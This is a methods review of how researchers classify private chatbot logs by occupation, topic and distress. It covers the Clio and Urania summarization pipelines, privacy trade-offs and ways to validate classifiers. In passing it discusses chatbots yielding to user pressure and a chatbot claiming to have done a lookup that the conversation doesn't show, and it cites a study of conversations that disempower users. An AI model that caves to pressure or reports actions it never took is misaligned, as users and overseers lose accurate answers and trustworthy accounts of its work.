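Handa and colleagues matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks. Claude first judged whether each conversation "possibly" involved an occupational task, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. O*NET has too many tasks for one prompt, so the researchers arranged them in a tree with 12 broad groups, 474 narrower ones and 19,530 individual tasks. For each remaining conversation, Claude chose the best option at each level. If several occupations shared a task, the researchers divided its conversations equally among them.

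The researchers applied this method to a million conversations from one week in December 2024. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of them. They also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and report qualitatively similar results.

The researchers checked the labels on 150 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases for the broad groups, 91.3% for the narrower groups and 86% for individual tasks. They acknowledge that users who submit feedback may differ from others. The model had also been prompted to choose the single most relevant task, which is a stricter standard than choosing an acceptable one.

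In a second analysis, Handa and colleagues grouped similar conversations and assigned each whole group to a task. The results correlated with the original ones at 0.95 or higher for broad occupational categories, but the correlation fell as low as 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. The two analyses used somewhat different samples, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers also point to nearly identical tasks, such as troubleshooting a network and doing initial debugging from log files. Two methods can both choose an acceptable task and still produce different rankings, so the shares for broad categories are much more trustworthy than a list of top tasks.

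**Automation and augmentation.** A separate prompt assigned conversations to one of five patterns:

- *Directive*: the user delegates a complete task with minimal interaction.
- *Feedback Loop*: the user mainly reports results back, such as error messages.
- *Task Iteration*: the user refines the output over several messages.
- *Learning*: the user wants an explanation.
- *Validation*: the user asks for a check of their own work.

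The researchers counted Directive and Feedback Loop as automation (43%) and the other three as augmentation (57%). In another check of 150 conversations, human raters agreed that the label was the best one for 90.7% of them.

The check doesn't show whether the five patterns belong in those two groups. In most Feedback Loop conversations, a user was debugging code and kept pasting in new errors. One could reasonably call that collaboration, which would lower the automation share. In a Directive conversation, the user might also rewrite the draft after copying it out of the chat, and the transcript wouldn't include that work. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and say the true augmentation share may be higher.

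The shares also depend on which conversations the denominator includes. Claude was prompted to answer "None" liberally when no pattern was clear, but the published shares add up to 100% without that label. If a fifth of conversations had been labeled "None", automation would be about 34% of all conversations instead of 43%.

### User goals and assistant actions in Copilot

Tomlinson and colleagues separated what the user wanted from what the assistant did. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's goal is to fix it, and the assistant's action is to give technical advice. Handa and colleagues asked only which task the assistant performed, so they might count the same conversation as help-desk work.

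The Copilot study used about 200,000 US conversations from January to September 2024, half of them sampled because users had rated a reply. It classified them using 332 work activities that different occupations share, which are broader than O*NET's individual tasks. GPT-4o summarized the user's goal and the assistant's action, and software ranked the activities by similarity to each summary. GPT-4o then judged every activity, 20 at a time. On average, it matched about three activities to the user and six to the assistant, and in 40% of conversations the two lists did not overlap.

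To calculate each activity's share, the researchers divided each conversation equally among its listed activities, separately for the user and the assistant. This keeps conversations with long lists from counting more than those with short ones. However, if the assistant's list has six activities, the main one gets a sixth of the conversation, the same as an incidental one.

Three of the authors checked the labels on 195 conversations, 95 of which they also used to improve the prompts. On the other 100, Cohen's kappa averaged about 0.51 between people and 0.40 between people and the model. Overall agreement was well over 90%, as is usual for rare labels. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the moderate kappas to unclear boundaries between activities, and write that many cases have no clear right answer. That is plausible, since the people also disagreed often, but the model agreed with them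 less than they agreed with one another.

The study then combined the labels into a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation:

score = sum over covered activities of (importance × completion rate × scope share)

An activity is covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its completion rate is the share of conversations in which the assistant completed the user's task, and its scope share is the share in which the assistant showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose an activity makes up 40% of a job and has a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 50%. It adds 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.16 to the score. The researchers average two scores, one based on user goals and one based on assistant actions.

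The labels for completion and scope are less reliable than those for activities. When Hicke and Tomlinson tested the completion classifier on other conversations, its agreement with two human raters had kappas of 0.29 and 0.12, and the raters' agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.25. These labels have little effect on the ranking of most occupations. A ranking based only on covered activities had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the final one. Visual design jobs are an exception. Several fell from the top 3% to the middle of the ranking once these labels were included, because Copilot often failed at their activities.

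Tomlinson and colleagues object to a common practice of counting the occupations in which AI covers some minimum share of tasks. Handa and colleagues, for example, reported AI use in at least a quarter of the tasks for about 36% of occupations. They counted a task if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five accounts. Fifteen conversations in a million is 0.0015%, far below the Copilot study's threshold. In Tomlinson and colleagues' own data, the share of the workforce with half of its tasks covered is close to 0% if a task must account for 1% of use to count as covered, and close to 100% if it must account for only 0.01%.

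This objection is convincing, particularly when the threshold is a fixed number of conversations. A larger sample would then make more tasks count as used even if people's habits stayed the same. The Copilot score also depends on a threshold, but the order of occupations stays fairly stable when the threshold changes. The researchers therefore recommend comparing occupations rather than interpreting a single score.

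Tomlinson and colleagues' distinction between goals and actions doesn't show which jobs AI will replace, and they warn against concluding that occupations with high scores for assistant actions will lose jobs or wages. Both studies also share O*NET's limits, including its focus on US occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues note that their Copilot study leaves out unpaid work at home.

### Why companies' shares differ

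According to National Review, Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with the 37.2% of Claude conversations in computer and mathematical occupations. Much of this gap comes from definitions. The Claude category also includes tasks such as network troubleshooting, and its percentage excludes conversations without an occupational task. Software development and programming alone made up about 25% of the remaining Claude conversations. Even if the researchers had excluded half of all conversations, those two groups would still be about 12% of the original total, nearly three times ChatGPT's share. Counting conversations instead of messages could explain some of the remaining difference, but Claude's users probably did write more code.

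The mix of users can make a large difference by itself. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimate that WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, overstates programming by a factor of four to seven relative to a broader sample. They attribute this to the technical users who chose the free research website where the conversations were collected.

Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. Different definitions of work are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because Microsoft sells Copilot to employers. The two products may still share users, since the same person may use Copilot in the office and ChatGPT at home.

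The first Claude study is harder to compare. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of conversations were not work, but they had first dropped conversations without a possible occupational task, and they counted "possibly work" as work. If they had dropped half of all conversations and those were not work, about 62% of the full sample would have been non-work.

Iscenko and colleagues report that attempts to automate a task from start to finish make up less than 10% of Gemini conversations in non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design. Anthropic's 43% figure for automation covers a wider range of tasks and uses a broader definition. A request for a draft email could be labeled Directive in Anthropic's scheme, which counts as automation, but "Partial Drafting and Generation" in Google's, which counts as collaboration. Non-routine cognitive work is about 65% of Google's work conversations.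 If all the other work conversations were automation, the overall share could reach about 41%, but it is probably much lower because Google describes work use as overwhelmingly collaborative. The two percentages therefore don't show whether Claude's users delegate more than Gemini's.

Researchers can tell whether a difference in results comes from the definitions or the users by applying two schemes to the same conversations, or one scheme to two sets of conversations. Comparisons in which both the scheme and the users differ are less informative. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare the 18.5% work share among their Indian users with OpenAI's global 27% and point to their younger sample to explain the gap. But they calculated the 18.5% with Anthropic's definition of work and counted conversations, while OpenAI used its own definition and counted messages.

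Small changes to a shared method can change the results. Counts and colleagues followed the Bing Copilot procedure closely, but used a smaller model and considered only the 20 most likely activities instead of all 332. They found an average of 1.7 user activities and 3.3 assistant activities per conversation, about half as many as in the earlier study. Office workers may ask for simpler things than Bing's users did, or the shorter list may have left out activities that the original procedure would have found. Running both versions on the same conversations would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

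## What is lost when conversations are summarized before labeling

Some pipelines, such as the one Google used for occupations and tasks, assign a conversation's final category based on a short summary instead of the conversation itself. If the summary leaves out a trait, no later step can recover it.

In an invented example, a user and a chatbot exchange 60 messages about a database that won't start. Halfway through, the user writes that she hasn't slept for days and no longer sees the point of anything, then pastes the next error message. A summary that described the conversation as a request for help repairing a database would be accurate, but a classifier that read only that summary would find no signs of distress.

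### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study Claude conversations without having staff read them. It has six steps:

1. *Extraction.* A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Some facets have fixed answers, such as the language or a concern score from 1 to 5. Others, such as the user's overall request, produce a summary of at most two sentences, in English and without proper nouns.
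2. *Embedding.* Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. *Clustering.* An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of center points among the embeddings and assigns each summary to the nearest one.
4. *Naming.* Claude reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words.
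5. *Building a hierarchy.* Claude proposes broader categories, merges near-duplicates and assigns each cluster to the best match. It repeats this until only a manageable number of top categories remains.
6. *Privacy filtering.* Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and Claude removes any whose description contains private information.

The summaries also protect privacy by leaving out personal details. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

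The model fills in facets with fixed answers directly from the full conversation. If one of these facets covered whether the user seemed distressed, the model might at least notice the message about not sleeping. Clusters, however, depend on the answer to one open-ended question, usually about the user's request or task.

### What Clio's tests measured

To test whether Clio could recover a known mix of topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which the researchers supplied. It placed 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy was 84% on a second set, which covered harmful subjects. The researchers attribute the lower figure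 partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test conversations worse.

This is good evidence that Clio can measure broad topics when each conversation has only one. But Claude wrote each conversation from a prompt about a narrow subject, so the test probably included few that changed topic. The topics averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test didn't cover rare ones. A conversation placed in the wrong small cluster also counted as correct if that cluster belonged to the right broad topic. When Clio had to create the broad topics itself, it put many conversations about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

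Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the sample came from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and summaries of these were accurate more often (98%) than summaries of the randomly chosen half (93%). Most errors occurred in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. When any of the requests were harmful, the summary usually focused on those. These omissions would make harmful requests look more common relative to the others.

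Reviewers then checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. This is a measure of precision, so it doesn't count conversations that belonged in a cluster but were placed elsewhere. The paper's examples of right and wrong assignments quote summaries, so the reviewers probably compared cluster names with summaries and would have missed errors in the summaries. If summary errors and clustering errors were independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations would have both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster (0.93 × 0.97).

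Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how three outside research groups used it to ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. Some questions that worked well on the public WildChat conversations produced misleading categories on Claude data.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) is much more cautious than the original paper. It says that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to topics and should not be cited for clusters about Claude's behavior or users' emotions. It also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in cluster size may be random. It recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to see what each category contains.

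### Omission

The reviewers who checked Clio's summaries judged whether each one accurately reflected the conversation. By that standard, they could reasonably have approved the summary about repairing a database. A summary can pass a general accuracy check and still lose the trait a later classifier needs.

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) measured omissions more directly. They had Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, summarize 192 short conversations between people and an AI assistant, with instructions to be concise but include all necessary details. Trained annotators compared each summary with the conversation and found that 29.7% of the summaries skipped at least one turn entirely, not counting greetings. The summaries most often skipped turns from the middle of the conversation, where the distressed message appears in the example.

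These conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, and their summaries had 2 to 9 sentences. Under a stricter standard that counted any missing detail, 73.4% of these summaries were incomplete, but Ramnath and colleagues call that standard unrealistic because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Clio's summaries have at most two sentences, however long the conversation is, so they probably leave out more.

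Newer models may omit less. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared 28 models and found that those trained to reason before answering wrote more complete summaries than other models of similar size. All the models did worse on meetings and screenplays, so a model's results on one kind of conversation may not apply to another.

Clustering can cause an omission even when the summary is complete. Suppose a user asks for help with a database and mentions feeling hopeless, and the one-sentence summary includes both. Most of the sentence is about the database, so its embedding will probably be closest to a cluster of database problems. If 2% of the summaries in that cluster mention distress, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be among the 50 that Claude reads when naming the cluster. But Clio prompts Claude for a name that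 reflects most of the summaries, so the name still shouldn't mention distress.

Each conversation also belongs to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover multiple topics.

### Invention

Summaries can also add things that nobody said. *DIAL-SUMMER* reports at least one "hallucination" in 70.3% of summaries, under a broad definition that includes turns in the wrong order, wrongly linked details, and reasons the user never gave. Many of these errors wouldn't change a topic label, but an invented reason or feeling could easily change a label for distress or intent.

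*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), a study of mistakes made by conversational AI, found that some summaries said a chatbot's mistake had upset the user when the dialogue contained no such reaction. A classifier that labeled emotions from those summaries would count distress that wasn't in the dialogue, and comparing its labels only with the summaries would not reveal the error.

The extraction question can lead Claude to invent an answer. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no option to answer "nothing", it will find a problem, however small, in every one. Anthropic gives the example of a facet for users' attitudes to running, where Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running and prefers to sit still. Anthropic removed one facet from the results it gave to the University of Oxford because it strongly suspected that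 a badly worded prompt had produced misleading clusters.

Cluster names can exaggerate further. In its 2024 prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that clusters describing harmful behavior are "slightly preferred". This helps safety staff find abuse but makes ordinary conversations look worse. In Anthropic's examples, agreeing with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy" and legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises against using such clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

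A more complete summary doesn't necessarily contain fewer invented details. In *SAUCE* (2026), which scores summaries by comparing them with the conversation, a smaller version of the DeepSeek-R1 model covered less of the conversation than the full model but added fewer outside details. In the comparison of 28 models, reasoning made summaries more complete but generally no more faithful to the conversation.

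### Flattened tone and sequence

A summary can mention the right event and still change how serious it seems. Summarizing the database conversation as "The user was frustrated by repeated errors" keeps some of the emotion but makes possible despair sound like ordinary annoyance. A classifier for negative feelings might still label the conversation correctly from this summary, but one for self-harm risk would probably get it wrong.

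The order of events matters most for labels about how a chatbot behaves. Suppose a user disputes an answer and the chatbot changes it. If the user gave good evidence first, the chatbot was right to change its answer. If the evidence came only after the change, the chatbot may have given in to pressure. The summary "the chatbot revised its answer after a discussion" fits both cases.

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, 24% of summaries put turns in the wrong order or attributed words to the wrong speaker, and 20.8% presented a speaker's claim as a fact. For example, when an assistant said it was looking up a recipe, a summary could present this as done, although the conversation doesn't show whether it was. Ramnath and colleagues consider this acceptable when little is at stake. It matters more in a study of chatbot honesty, because the summary hides the difference between what the chatbot said it did and what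 it did.

### Small clusters

Clio's size limits remove some conversations even when every earlier step was correct. The limits apply to each cluster, so whether a trait disappears from the results depends partly on how finely the software divides the conversations. Suppose 600 users each have one conversation that shows distress, and the minimum cluster size is ten users. All 600 conversations would appear in the results if the software put them in one cluster, but none would if it split them into 100 clusters of six by the kind of problem each user was working on.

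Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small to publish instead of dropping them, but this can combine unrelated activities under one description. It also plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, after outside privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though they couldn't identify any users. The higher minimum should protect privacy better, but it will also remove or merge more of the rare uses.

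So a missing cluster is weak evidence that a behavior doesn't occur. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent and isn't useful for finding rare but serious cases. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety enforcement, it turns off the size limits and lets only a small number of authorized staff see the results.

### The limit on what a summary can preserve

A result from information theory, called the data-processing inequality, gives a general limit. A summary written only from a conversation cannot contain more information about a trait than the conversation did. In symbols, if T is the trait, C the conversation and S the summary:

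I(T; S) ≤ I(T; C)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps all the information in the conversation about the trait. The same limit applies to each later step, so a cluster assignment based on the summary can't contain more information about the trait than the summary does. The inequality assumes that the summarizer has no other information about the user, such as earlier conversations.

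Summarizing a conversation removes information, but it can still make labels more accurate. The best possible classifier for full conversations would do at least as well as the best possible classifier for summaries, but real classifiers are imperfect. One that reads 60 messages full of code may overlook a single sentence about hopelessness that a summary focused on the user's state of mind would put first.

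The benefit of summarizing depends on what researchers ask the summarizer to report. If they ask only about the user's request, the summary will probably omit her distress. If they ask about her feelings, the summary may include it, but researchers who already know which trait they want could have a classifier check for it directly. They could also have the model quote the relevant messages before choosing a label, which would reduce distraction while keeping the full text available. Summaries are more useful for finding topics that nobody thought to ask about, because removing differences in length and structure makes conversations about the same subject easier to group.

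Few studies seem to label the same conversations from both the full text and summaries. The closest experiments vary the summary. In *Mitigating Semantic Drift* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek summarized counseling sessions, and each rated all three models' summaries for six qualities, including empathy and a nonjudgmental attitude. This can show how much a rating depends on which model wrote the summary. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, summaries from a model with stronger reasoning improved error detection in most experiments. That suggests the choice of summarizer affects the labels, but it doesn't show whether full conversations would have been better.

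### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 show distress. Summaries of those 1,000 mention the distress 70% of the time. A classifier flags 95% of the summaries that mention distress and 1% of those that don't.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, kept in the summary | 700 | 665 |
| Distress, missing from the summary | 300 | 3 |
| No distress | 99,000 | 990 |
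| Total | 100,000 | 1,658 |

The classifier flags 668 of the 1,000 distressed conversations, so the sensitivity of the whole pipeline is about 67%:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.668

If people checked the classifier by labeling the same summaries, they would measure a sensitivity of 95%, because they would count the 300 cases missing from the summaries as correct negatives. A classifier that read the full conversations, with the same false positive rate, would find more cases if its sensitivity was above 67%. Its sensitivity might be below that in long coding conversations, and the summaries would then be the better choice.

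The table assumes that summaries never report distress that was absent from the conversation. If this happened in just 2% of the 99,000 conversations without distress, the classifier would flag about 2,850 of them instead of 990. The measured prevalence would rise from 1.7% to 3.5%, although the true figure is 1%. When a trait is rare, falsely adding it to summaries at a low rate can change the measured prevalence much more than omitting it at a high rate.

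### Urania and the cost of formal privacy

Clio's privacy filters depend on a language model following instructions, so they offer no mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a Google system that does. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can change the published results. For two corpora x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E, a method M must satisfy:

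Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A system meets the condition by adding random noise to its calculations. Further processing of the published results can't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original conversations again. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a user with many conversations.

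Like Clio, Urania begins with summaries and embeddings, but it adds noise when it chooses the cluster centers. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. Urania then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from only the most frequent keywords.

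Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the simplified version's topics also appeared in Urania's results. They also asked a language model which system's summary better described a conversation.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered | Model preferred Urania |
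|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | none | 90.7% | not reported |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% | 64% |

The loss is large and grows quickly as the setting gets stronger. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but topic coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, although they couldn't tell which. At the strongest setting, only about 300 clusters remained. Part of the loss comes from the keyword list. At the "low" setting, using a list chosen by a language model raised coverage from 46.1% to 58.9%.

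Even the strongest setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee. Cluster sizes and the keyword list each add 1 to ε, bringing it to 5, so one conversation can make a result up to about 148 times as likely. That is the worst case, and actual leaks may be much smaller. A simple attack on 100 synthetic conversations tried to guess whether a sensitive conversation was present. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work showing that Clio is vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct private information.

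Some of Urania's quality scores don't account for the topics it loses. For example, the average similarity between each Urania summary and the nearest one from the simplified Clio stayed between 0.73 and 0.77, even at the strongest setting. This average only measures whether the surviving summaries resemble real topics.

The preference for Urania's summaries is also weak evidence. A later Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), cites it as a sign of quality, with the words "evaluators preferred", but the evaluators were language models. When a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio's description was about Russian language support, while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues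 suggest that human judges might be better at noticing such losses.

Chen and colleagues tested how many questions a researcher could answer from Urania's published output alone. On WildChat, a model using that output answered 6% to 7% of factual questions correctly. They also tested open-ended questions about synthetic conversations, with the privacy parameter ε set to 1. The data supported about 65% of the statements in the model's answers, but those answers covered only 18% of the findings they should have included.

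SHIP, the researchers' own system, starts from the questions analysts want to answer. It labels each conversation on the relevant attributes and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. It correctly answered 53% to 63% of the factual questions on WildChat. The test suits a system designed around known questions, and the researchers say SHIP may also have benefited because the reference answers used the same three-level structure. Urania is intended for exploration, which the test didn't measure. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that deciding what to count before discarding the text preserves much more of the information needed to count it.

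When Chen and colleagues used SHIP to record the order of topics in synthetic conversations, the published data still contained too many short sequences, and SHIP failed to recover the long ones. Each exact sequence was rare, even when its individual topics were common. A conversation that moved from code to distress and back to code could disappear in the same way.

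## Checking a classifier when nobody may read the conversations

The best way to check a classifier is to draw a random sample from the logs it labels and have people label the same conversations without seeing its answers. A random sample has roughly the same mix of topics, languages and difficult cases as the whole corpus, so the classifier's error rates on the sample are good estimates of its error rates on the corpus, which affect the published percentage. But somebody has to read the sample, and companies often don't allow that. OpenAI writes that researchers did not view raw messages for its Signals statistics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with Claude can disempower users, used classifiers to process about 1.5 million interactions without human review.

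Removing names doesn't make logs safe to read, because people describe themselves in other ways. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a filter to find messages such as "I am a single mom of two". If she also mentions her job and the small town she lives in, a reader might recognize her. Researchers therefore usually check their classifiers on other conversations and assume the results apply to the private logs.

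### The ChatGPT usage study

The best-known example is the 2025 study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard. They drew a random sample of messages that users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, they sampled conversations and then picked one message from each. The newer Signals series samples messages directly, which changes some of the shares.

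OpenAI describes the following steps for Signals, which uses the same classifications. An internal tool based on a language model removes personal information, and the pipeline separates the message from the user's account. A classifier then reads the message with up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, each cut to at most 5,000 characters. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, explains in his newsletter Forklightning that ten messages was a compromise, because a single message often lacks context but some people keep one conversation going as they jump between topics. The classifier received no information about the user's education or occupation, although Deming thinks that information would probably have improved its guesses.

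In addition to labeling work, topic and intent, the researchers used separate prompts to label the matching O*NET work activity and how satisfied the user seemed with the exchange. They checked the prompts against human labels on messages from the public WildChat collection.

A critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist points out that this check used only 149 conversations, and that the people who labeled them often disagreed. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for interaction quality, which was the label for user satisfaction and the least reliable one. A kappa of 0.13 is barely better than chance, so those labels are too inconsistent to show whether a classifier is right. The study's figures for interaction quality deserve much less trust than its figures for topics.

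*WildFeedback* (2024), which also used WildChat, shows that satisfaction can be labeled. People agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.70 on signs of satisfaction and 0.54 on signs of dissatisfaction. The classifier's kappas were almost as high, at 0.69 and 0.50. Yet it found only 48.4% of the dissatisfied cases, with a precision of 83.3%, so it flagged about 58% as many cases as people did (0.484 / 0.833). Counting its labels would have made users look considerably happier than the human labels did.

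### Public and donated conversations

WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers collect their conversations. Because the corpus is public, anyone can repeat a check, look at the mistakes and dispute the human labels, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with its private logs.

But WildChat's users chose an unusual way to reach a chatbot, which *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns may attract people with sensitive or disallowed requests. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct group of conversations about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. According to Simon Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, Washington Post journalists put 21% of 458 WildChat queries under creative writing and role play. Most WildChat conversations also have only one exchange, so they can't show much about how a classifier handles the tenth message of a long conversation.

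A public corpus is a much better check when it is also the corpus under study. *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations* (The Washington Post, 2025) used English conversations that people had shared through public links and that the Internet Archive had saved. People sorted a random 500 of them by topic, and AI sorted 2,000, including the same 500. Any difference between the two sets of labels on those 500 is direct evidence about that corpus. But people probably share conversations they find useful, funny or impressive, so the results may not describe ordinary use.

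Volunteers can also donate their own chat histories, which come from the real product and include long conversations. The donors can answer questions that no one could settle by reading the conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* had survey answers from its donors, so one of the researchers could check 100 random inputs per model, comparing the model's guesses about age or gender with what the donors had reported.

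Donated conversations are also useful when public ones contain too little on a subject. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorted donated health conversations from four countries into categories such as symptom questions and medical paperwork. The classifier's labels matched human ones 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, and agreement was at least 80% in three of the four countries. This is good evidence of the classifier's accuracy for these donors, but weaker evidence for people who would never share their medical questions and may phrase them differently.

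For rare behavior, researchers can look for people who have experienced it. Participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) submitted their own conversations, which gave the researchers examples they could read and that a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly miss. Researchers can use such a collection to test whether a classifier recognizes delusional conversations, but not to estimate how often it would wrongly flag ordinary ones among millions.

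### Conversations submitted as feedback

When users rate a reply or report a bug, they can agree to send the conversation to the company. Staff may then read it, as they did in the Claude studies of occupational tasks and values. In another study, Anthropic had three people label 11 such conversations and settle their disagreements. Each person then labeled a total of 100 independently. Anthropic compared their answers with Claude's on the type of conversation, whether it involved content creation, and whether Claude pushed back against the user.

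Feedback has an advantage over WildChat because it comes from the company's own product and current users. But people are more likely to rate a reply that pleased or annoyed them. A user is probably more likely to press the thumbs-down button after Claude bluntly contradicts them than after a gentle "you may want to check that". The sample would contain too many obvious cases of pushback, which would make the classifier's sensitivity look higher than it is.

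*Who's in Charge?* used feedback conversations at an earlier stage, to develop its classifiers. A model summarized what those conversations showed about users' empowerment. To define the labels, a person judged examples generated by a model until the boundary between labels seemed clear. This helps clarify what a label means, but someone still has to measure how often the finished classifier applies it correctly.

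### Synthetic conversations and agreement between models

Researchers can also have a language model write test conversations. Nobody's privacy is at stake, and the researchers know which trait they asked for. They can also test a suspected weakness directly. For example, the critic at Thoughtful Technologist invented a conversation that was all about work but ended with a casual message, and the classifier labeled that message as non-work.

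This test reveals a weakness for anyone labeling whole conversations. The result is less clearly an error in the ChatGPT study, where the prompt covers only the last message and a "thanks" after a work task could reasonably get either label. The test also can't show how many real messages are like this one, and even thousands of synthetic conversations wouldn't, because whoever writes the instructions decides the mix. Models also tend to write what they were told to write, so a synthetic user with a health worry will usually say so. This is one reason that Clio's 94% accuracy on conversations written by Claude may not apply to real ones.

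Another option is to run two different models on the private logs and count how often they disagree. This tests them on the real conversations without anyone having to read them. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. So if they disagree on 12% of conversations, their error rates add up to at least 12%, and at least one model is wrong on 6% or more.

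Agreement between two models can't put an upper limit on their errors, because both can misread a conversation in the same way, as a classifier and human labelers can. Models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes, so the measured percentage could be far off even when they agree on 99% of conversations. High agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the labels are accurate, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

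### Review inside a restricted environment

A company could instead let a few trained reviewers read a random sample on a secure system that prevents copying and releases only the counts of right and wrong labels. Of these options, only this one measures all kinds of error on the real logs. It also provides the random human-labeled sample that most statistical corrections need.

Users still lose a little privacy, because a stranger reads what they wrote. Companies that promise nobody reads the conversations would have to change the promise or ask users for permission, and the users who agree may differ from those who don't. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's account of the review.

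Chatterji and colleagues used a "data clean room" to link message labels to records of users' employment and education, and published results only for groups that were large enough. No one read messages there. A similar system could release a table of the classifier's hits and misses without releasing any text.

### When accuracy carries over

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of WildChat messages correctly. To conclude that it also labels about 90% of private ChatGPT messages correctly, researchers have to assume that:

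1. The two corpora contain similar kinds of conversations in similar proportions.
2. Conversations with the same label are about equally hard to classify in both.
3. The classifier receives its input in the same form.
4. The labels mean the same thing.

The first assumption is doubtful for the ChatGPT study. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dates the original WildChat conversations to between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024, so they end just as the ChatGPT sample begins. They mostly involve GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. According to Deming, the share of ChatGPT messages about writing then fell from 34% to 24% in a year, technical help fell from nearly 12% to 5%, and multimedia grew after OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4. Even a perfect copy of ChatGPT's logs from early 2024 would therefore not have matched the mix of uses in summer 2025.

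Researchers can partly correct for a different mix of labels. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson labeled 300 WildChat conversations, 100 each that the classifier had called completed, partially completed and not completed. Their own labels matched the classifier's in 52% and 39% of cases. After weighting the three groups by their real shares of WildChat, they estimated 72% and 81% for the whole corpus. The figures rose only because the easier group counted for more. A company could weight the results the same way for its private logs, because it knows how often the classifier assigns each label there, but this works only if each label is right equally often in both corpora.

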